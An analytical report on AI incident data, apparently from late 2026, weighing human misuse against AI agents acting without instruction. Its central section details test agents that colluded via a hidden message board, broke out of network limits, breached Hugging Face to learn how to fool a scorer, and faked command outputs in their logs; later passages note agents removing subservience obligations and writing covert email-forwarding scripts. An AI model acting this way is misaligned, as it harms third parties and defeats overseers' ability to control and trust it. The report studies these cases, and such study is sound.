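| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |

The MIT tracker's larger set of incidents is more evenly divided, with about half tagged as intentional as of November 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that malicious actors are the largest risk category and that most of those cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The share of incidents with an intentional cause and the share with a human cause both rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

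The coding scheme behind the 71% in the table attributes an incident to AI when the harm arises from the system's own decisions or actions, which include "generating harmful content". That would cover a chatbot inventing a legal case, and might cover a deepfake that a person ordered. The 71% therefore does not show that AI systems acting alone cause most of the harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model sorts the incidents. The model reads the reports on each incident, writes a summary and assigns a cause, an intent and a type of risk. A second request to the model rates how severe the harm was.

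This overlap is large. Only 289 incidents had a human or "other" cause, so the classifier must have coded at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents as caused by AI. Many of these are probably misuse in the sense used here. The "human" category is also broader than misuse, because it includes mistakes such as choosing poor training data.

Many of the other AI-caused entries are ordinary malfunctions. The classifier put 253 incidents under "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to work reliably. A robotaxi that drives onto a flooded road would fit there. The wider category of system failures contains 261 incidents, so at most eight fall under its other headings, which include AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Such behavior is therefore the main classification for fewer than 1% of the 988 incidents.

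Incidents are also classified inconsistently. In a May 2025 copy, the AI Incident Database had 270 system failures and 157 cases of malicious use. By July 2026, it had 261 system failures and 283 cases of malicious use. Recorded malicious use rose by 80%, but the number of system failures fell, so some failures must have been reclassified or removed. Mylius also found in spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give.

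The OECD monitor has far more entries, and they are harder to interpret. In September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), comes from an article in which experts warn about scams in general. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about a general problem.

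*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cleaned up the records on a larger scale. It combined the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, kept only the OECD entries in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. That is a better starting point for counting, but a single fake photograph and a fraud with thousands of victims can still each count as one incident.

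### What the records miss

A developer can see only what people do with its own models. An attacker might ask Claude for code, test it with another company's model and write the ransom note with a third, so each company would see only a part that looks fairly harmless. Developers also choose which cases to publish. A dramatic report can also serve as advertising, and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 ends by recommending AI for cyber defence.

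Other companies publish little. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The databases therefore depend heavily on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harms.

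An editor's interests can also greatly affect which cases are recorded. Atherton became curious about manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked back through the local news. Of the 25 political influence entries in the roundup for May to July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The search preserved cases that foreign media had ignored, and equally thorough searches elsewhere might find many similar ones.

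A rising count of incidents can also reflect more use of AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American chatbot conversations with a harmful response about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which people sought support on those subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers could not calculate a similar share for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Nobody knows, therefore, whether each attempt has become more dangerous.

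The largest gap may be openly released models, which people can download and run on their own computers, so no company sees their requests or can ban them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applied to hacking, a group could have run something like the GTG-1002 campaign in private by early 2026. But the estimate is for general ability, and the lag may be longer or shorter for hacking. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware. Some criminals will still prefer a commercial service. The ShinyHunters affiliate used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, with an access key stolen from a victim.

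Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, and points to the safeguards that restrict them. These safeguards may well work, but criminals who expect a refusal or a ban can switch to an open model. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean either less misuse or more undetected misuse.

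## Recorded cases of AI agents acting without instruction

When an agent acts without instruction, most of the evidence is in the logs of the company that ran it, so outsiders depend on that company to publish the case unless a victim notices first. The best documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. The victim, the agent's developer and a team of outside researchers all published accounts of it.

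### The test and the agents

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could break into software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for such work, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

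Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%). Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents looked for improper methods when they could not find a proper way to finish a task.

They held these discussions on a message board they had made after discovering that they could leave notes for one another in a service OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later studied the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July,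 and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The attackers made up 3.5% of them if there were 20,000, or 1.4% if there were 50,000. These percentages are a poor guide to how willing the agents were to take part, because most never used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

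The agents also organised themselves. One with an unusually large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer.

This makes "uninstructed" a slightly awkward description, since many of the agents were following another agent's orders. But no person or outside attacker had given those orders, so the case still fits the official definition of a control incident. OpenAI thinks the behavior came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool.

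### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The technical report in August also described the agents as cheats looking for answers online.

Wijk and colleagues disagree that the agents' main motive was to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that other people's test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

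The agents were mistaken about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained their flags, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by handing them in and did not need the attack even to cheat.

Stealing an answer and studying how to deceive an examiner both break the rules, but the second is closer to evading oversight. On this point the outside account is more convincing, because it draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Those records are also somewhat reassuring, because whenever agents wrote about faking their records, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents wanted to deceive human reviewers.

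The accounts also differ on whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The article also claims that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Their instructions also allowed them to use only the specified weakness. Carreira may well be right that the agents meant no damage, but Fortune's broader claim does not fit what they wrote.

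OpenAI and the outside team also disagree about tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to return a false result. These were small and obvious tests, and the steps used to set up the deception remained visible. Still, a person or program reading one of those records would have seen some false output. Unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of logs, its statement seems too strong.

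### How the companies found out

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the same package service, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network during an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the run and found the agents' improvised message board, but decided there was no need to stop.

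On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service, causing it to fail. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new message board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time how significant the messages were.

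Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack was detected by monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out suspicious events. The company published the disclosure on 16 July and correctly described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but it did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

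An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The files they recovered included Hugging Face passwords and access keys, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled during its own response. The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's July statement that its security team discovered the activity "internally" is therefore true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about nine days after they first broke in.

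Luck seems to have helped end the attack. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process cut these runs short. Neither company has claimed it stopped those agents on purpose.

### Damage

Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several passwords and keys, but found no sign of tampering with the public models or data sets on its site. According to OpenAI's later account, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied some private data, some of it encrypted, into public areas of the site. One agent changed a private code collection and proposed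 the change for adoption, but the change never reached a released product.

The agents accessed much less customer content than they could have. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they accessed only five customer data sets, which appeared to be about the security tests. The main burden fell on Hugging Face's staff. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that a lawsuit by the state of California alleges Hugging Face's security team had to spend two weeks on repairs.

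The agents' narrow aim limited the damage more than any barrier did. A criminal group with the same access might have demanded a ransom or hidden malicious code in software that thousands of other companies download. The breach is therefore weak evidence that agents will do great harm without instruction, but good evidence that they can get the access needed to do it. It is also a warning about misuse, since OpenAI expects criminals to start using groups of agents like these.

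### How far the inquiry went

OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood for the investigation, but it let them use its models for free for the analysis. It agreed with them in advance on the dates and the seven questions, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. The three researchers had six days on site and could not run the research model that had led the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach. The researchers caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

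The agreed questions also did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, all of which matter for predicting future cases.

OpenAI partly answered the last of these by searching old training records, where it found that the research model had earned rewards for similar tricks. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time from there and was rewarded again. This kind of probing became more common as training went on.

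These records support Soares's argument about training on difficult tasks. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board, as one would expect if persistence was part of the cause.

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, though each of these had appeared in training since May. Few developers can be sure that every task they set is possible, and OpenAI admits that the scale of its training makes this hard to ensure.

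OpenAI has better grounds for saying that its customers face less risk. When it repeated the test with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level in preliminary experiments. If, for example, one run in 50 attacked infrastructure without those protections and one in 5,000 did with them, a million runs under similar pressure would still produce about 200 attacks. The real number should be far lower because most customers never put an agent under that much pressure, but nobody has measured how often customers do so.

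### Other cases in 2026

Developers disclosed many more incidents after July. In September, OpenAI released the first batch under a new disclosure framework, which Forlini (2026) covers in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In one of the six, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI had earlier confirmed that its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI had treated the wiki posts as a research finding about misalignment and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

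The table lists other cases. The May and 19 July cases come from OpenAI's technical report. The health data case and the 20 September escape are allegations in the California lawsuit. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes the email case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November.

| Date | Developer | Setting | What the agents did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Training | Reached the internet and used six exposed Hugging Face access keys that belonged to other people | Unauthorised use of accounts |
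| Disclosed in July | Anthropic | Tests | Broke into three outside organisations | Unauthorised access |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Tests | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Tests (alleged) | Got into a foreign government's databases containing health information | Unauthorised access; extent unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training (alleged) | Escaped during a training session | Unclear |
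| Autumn | OpenAI | Unclear | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient | None, because the agent never ran them |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, which may be the health data case. In the email case, the agent wrote the scripts after its context, the working memory of what it had been doing, was reset. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but it isn't sure. If so, a measure against misuse may have produced uninstructed behaviour. The case is a near-miss at most, since the agent sent nothing.

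OpenAI appears in the table more often than any other company, but this is poor evidence that its agents misbehave more, because a public breach, an outside inquiry and a lawsuit have made records of their behavior public. The UK institute's 122 test runs are evidence against that conclusion, since an Anthropic model accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has yet ruled on the claim, and Bonta has a reason to count broadly. He also accuses OpenAI of answering a demand for documents with a 14-page letter that mostly repeated published facts. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models and internal records, which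 may improve independent counts.

Nearly all of these cases arose in tests or training, where companies run their newest models, often with filters off, and record what happens in detail. Customers usually have older models and more safeguards, but they also have real databases and bank accounts, and nobody systematically checks their logs for misbehaviour.

### Cases from ordinary use

The deletion of PocketOS's database is one of the clearest examples from ordinary business, and it became known because the damage was so large. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, looks for less dramatic cases by searching the social network X for conversations that users post. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method.

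Their software collects posts that contain both a term for an AI system and a term associated with scheming, or secretly pursuing unintended goals. It keeps only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so there is some record of what the AI did. A first screening removes irrelevant posts. The software then scores the remaining reports out of 9 for how clearly they show scheming, and counts those that score 5 or more. Finally, the researchers merge reports of the same event.

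Researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. Some coding agents got around protections against deleting files, and users lost important work. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

The 698 incidents include both scheming and what the Centre calls "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be covert or contrary to the user's wishes without being both. An agent that openly ignores an instruction would qualify. Including such cases makes the count more useful for studying uninstructed action, which need not be secret, but less useful as evidence that AI systems plot against their users.

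The evidence also varies in quality. A link to a shared chat is hard to fake, but anyone can edit a screenshot or leave out the instruction that prompted a strange reply. People are also more likely to post something funny or alarming than a minor overstep. Users cannot post what they never noticed, so collecting cases from their posts will tend to miss those in which an agent hid its behaviour well.

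The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But the Centre does not know how much work agents did in each month. If people gave agents 100 million jobs in October and 490 million in March, for example, posted incidents could have risen 4.9-fold while the risk per job stayed the same.

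Use of AI agents grew over this period, and people gave them longer tasks, which create more opportunities to overstep. The Centre's count could therefore keep rising even if agents became safer per hour of work.

The Centre's monthly count peaked at about 300 in July 2026, compared with an average of 116 in the first six months of data. The Hugging Face breach became public that month and may have prompted people to look for odd behaviour in their own agents and post about it. This single month's figure is therefore even weaker evidence of a trend than the earlier rise.

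METR keeps a shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and grades each case by severity. The list contained 44 cases in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

| Source of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
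| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 published cases occurred in real use. Anthropic's share of them is high because it published more detail, so a company could look good on this list by publishing nothing.

Each case gets one score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight someone would need to catch or stop the agent. The levels range from staying within the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranks the cases within each level.

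Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases. This is encouraging, but the list includes only cases that someone caught, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. The Hugging Face agents then went a little further than those on the list by inserting false results into their own records.

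In a few of the cases, the agents' actions were nearly as severe as those needed to set up what METR calls a minimal "rogue deployment". But the agents appeared far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

### Negligence and the word "rogue"

Some people think "rogue" is the wrong word for any of these agents. On this view, developers gave powerful software too much access and poor limits, and it did what they should have expected. Simon Willison said something like this about the UK institute's tests. If they are right, calling the agent rogue shifts the blame from a careless company to its product.

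There is a lot of evidence that OpenAI was negligent in the Hugging Face case. It set impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, let thousands of agents share a service and restarted its tests within days of finding that agents had taken control of it. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer crime law, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Hugging Face's chief executive was more forgiving. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as believing strongly that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

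The objection is also right that "rogue" is misleading if it suggests a machine with ambitions of its own. The agents cheated to pass a test that people had given them, but the records contain no evidence of any goal beyond a passing score and the success of the other agents taking the test.

But responsibility for an act is different from its cause. A kennel that leaves its gate open is responsible if a dog gets out and bites a neighbour, but the open gate doesn't explain why one dog bites and another doesn't. Likewise, OpenAI may owe Hugging Face compensation even though nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack it.

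Two comparisons suggest that both the company's precautions and the model's behaviour were causes. OpenAI found that one precaution, changing the instructions and software, could cut attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold. In the UK institute's tests, agents had open internet access, but only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions. This limited evidence suggests that models differ in how they behave when given similar freedom.

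The criticism that developers simply gave the agents access is fair for PocketOS, whose agent had permission to delete data without asking, but only partly fair for Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. More careful staff would probably have stopped the test in June, but they could not have fixed the flaw beforehand.

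Carelessness contributes to misuse as well. If a developer's weak safeguards let a criminal use its model for fraud, the developer may share the blame, but the case is still fraud. Likewise, an action that an AI agent takes without instruction is still uninstructed, even if someone's carelessness contributed to it.

Negligence matters for predicting how many more cases there will be. If companies can prevent most of them with ordinary precautions, the number could fall quickly even as agents become more capable. OpenAI's record is discouraging. It had warnings in May, June and early July, tightened its controls after the breach, and then, according to California, lost control of another agent in September.

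## What experts and official bodies judge

People comparing the chances of catastrophes that have never happened must rely partly on judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Few surveys have people rate both human misuse and AI acting against human wishes. The most detailed recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

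### How a panel of 272 rated the two risks

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Of the 227 who said where they worked, 102 were at universities and only nine at companies that build the leading models.

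The study covered 24 risks. For each one, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expert might put 10 points on level 1, 20 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 25 on level 4 and 15 on level 5. That gives a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of:

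0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15

The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards, and again on the assumption that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Three of the 24 risks bear directly on the comparison:

| Risk | Panel members claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
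|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| AI having dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |

The experts ranked misuse above misalignment. Weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity rating, 3.49, while AI pursuing its own goals was outside the top five. When the researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the largest share for any risk. Disinformation and surveillance, another kind of misuse, came third with 22.1%.

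In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says the rating is high because AI is improving especially fast at coding and hacking, and most modern infrastructure depends on software. This is a good reason to worry about cyberattacks, but it applies both to human misuse and to agents acting on their own, since an agent that breaks into a company without instruction uses the same skills as one working for a criminal.

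The lead is also small, since the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% for misalignment. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from different but overlapping groups. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone answered it. But it offered three categories of deliberate misuse and only one for AI pursuing its own goals, which could have split the votes of people worried about misuse.

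The "dangerous capabilities" category makes the comparison harder still, because it covers skills such as deception and hacking whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. An expert who feared a misaligned AI that was good at hacking could have counted that fear under this category. The panel's highest-rated risk therefore includes both misuse and misalignment, in unknown proportions. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap.

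### Who answered and what they were asked

The panel's figures are probably more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for this overall probability and warn against inferring a high one. Even 21.5% is high for five years, and forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most of that difference could come from the definition, because a catastrophe in one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths.

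Selection could explain some of it too. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who work on AI risk and volunteer for a long survey about it may well be more worried than their colleagues. An earlier survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

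An average can also hide a wide split. If ten of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks gave a 90% chance of catastrophe, and the other 74 gave about 12%, the average would still be about 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that misalignment was among the most disputed risks. Some panel members doubted that current kinds of AI could have goals of their own. Others thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

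Another problem for this comparison is that the scale's top level includes both a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and human extinction. If misuse were more likely to cause a disaster near the bottom of that level, and misaligned AI more likely to cause one near the top, the panel could be right that catastrophic misuse is more probable even though misaligned AI was the greater threat to human survival.

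The panel also answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed. It finished in November 2025, the month Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign and eight months before the Hugging Face breach. One expert thought leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours without help by 2030. On METR's tests, models were finishing tasks of about a working week by late 2026. Panel members who expected slower progress might now raise their estimates for both risks, but it is less clear whether they would change which risk they rank higher.

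### The 2020 survey

Respondents to an older survey put the risks in the opposite order. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers worked at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 under its earlier name. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and say which scenario had led to it.

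On average, they gave 26% of the probability to war and misuse together, 25% to "other" scenarios, and the remaining half or so to scenarios in which AI systems take over. Some "other" answers also described variations on a takeover, so the true share for takeover was probably higher.

These percentages show how respondents divide the risk among causes if an existential catastrophe from AI happens, not how likely they think one is. Two respondents could both answer 26% for war and misuse, but if one thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%, they put the chance of one from war and misuse at 0.26% and 5.2% respectively.

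The wording also made the results harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios overlapped, and advised people to treat the results only as rough indications of what respondents found plausible. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader objected that one question combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The reply was that humanity could avoid either disaster by making different decisions about AI, though the instructions should have said so. Respondents could therefore have given the same answer whether they feared a war fought with AI or a failure to use AI against some other threat.

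The two surveys differ in their respondents as well as their questions, and the researchers in 2020 came mostly from organisations founded to study extreme risks. Many experts may well consider misuse the larger danger in the next few years and AI takeover the larger danger to humanity's survival, but these surveys can't establish that. Someone would have to put both questions to the same people to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the respondents.

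### The international reports

Official reports have mostly described misuse and loss of control without ranking them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. It counts loss of control as a malfunction and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause this. It cites real cases of some kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, but this difference in evidence does not show which risk is larger.

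The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly that September. According to Hindustan Times, the panel treated loss of control as a practical threshold that a system crosses when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it. Panel member Qinghua Lu called for safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it and remain effective as agents improve.

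The same event can meet one definition and not the other. OpenAI did not reliably constrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and took about nine days to learn what they had done. That was arguably a loss of control under the UN panel's definition. It did not meet the February definition, because people stopped the agents and repaired the systems. People may therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether loss of control has begun or is still hypothetical.

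Some governments want binding rules on control. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which proposes compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail safety and control benchmarks. Such a law could block models useful to criminals as well as models that ignore their limits. It would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing a model it had not released.

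### Whether people will stay in control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among those who say loss of control has begun. According to Hindustan Times, he told a conference in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to its agents, and that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. He also asked how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

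The first claim is broadly right in the UN panel's sense, since OpenAI's agents did take administrator control of some of the company's research systems. But the events of July are much weaker evidence about agents keeping power forever. The agents were working toward a passing score and did not try to keep what they had taken after the test ended. Russell's larger worry also depends on future agents being much harder to stop. This could happen if agents' ability to hide their actions improves faster than companies' ability to monitor them.

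Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, responded to a colleague's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. An employee gains little by saying this about his own company's product, so he is more likely to mean it. However, people who choose to work on AI safety tend to be worried already. His estimate also runs to about 2036, so the chance before 2030 could still be very small.

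In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

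Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse more seriously but doubt that developers can prevent it by training models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, because the harm depends on facts that are not in the request. An email filter can check the sender's address and the links, and it works whichever model wrote the message. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive. The argument is convincing for phishing, where there are many chances to improve a filter, but less so for a biological weapon, where a single failure could be disastrous and defences such as vaccines can take months to produce.

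Records of use since then support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. Most businesses outside software have been slow to adopt agents, and banks restricted theirs after the July break-ins, as one would expect if firms respond to danger in the usual way. The breach is harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI had more expertise than almost any of its customers, and its monitoring raised an alarm, but its staff still let the test continue. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI failed to apply ordinary precautions, and that its normal product settings cut such attacks more than a hundredfold in early experiments.

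Much of the disagreement with Russell is therefore about whether such precautions will keep working as agents improve. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the number of incidents per million agent runs should fall as companies learn from them, even as the total rises with use. If the rate keeps rising at companies that have taken the obvious precautions, their position will be much harder to defend. Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed to check whether the rate is rising or falling.

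Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats both dangers as serious and distinct. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses, in order, AI systems that act against people, individuals who use AI to cause destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. Separating the two kinds of misuse is helpful because they call for different defences. A model's refusal may stop a lone attacker who lacks the skill to build a weapon, but it will not stop a government that trains its own model and decides what the model refuses.

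### When misuse means giving an agent an order

Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment should be dropped. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction made sense while AI systems were tools. Once they are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that first step, events could look almost the same as if the agent had decided to do it unprompted.

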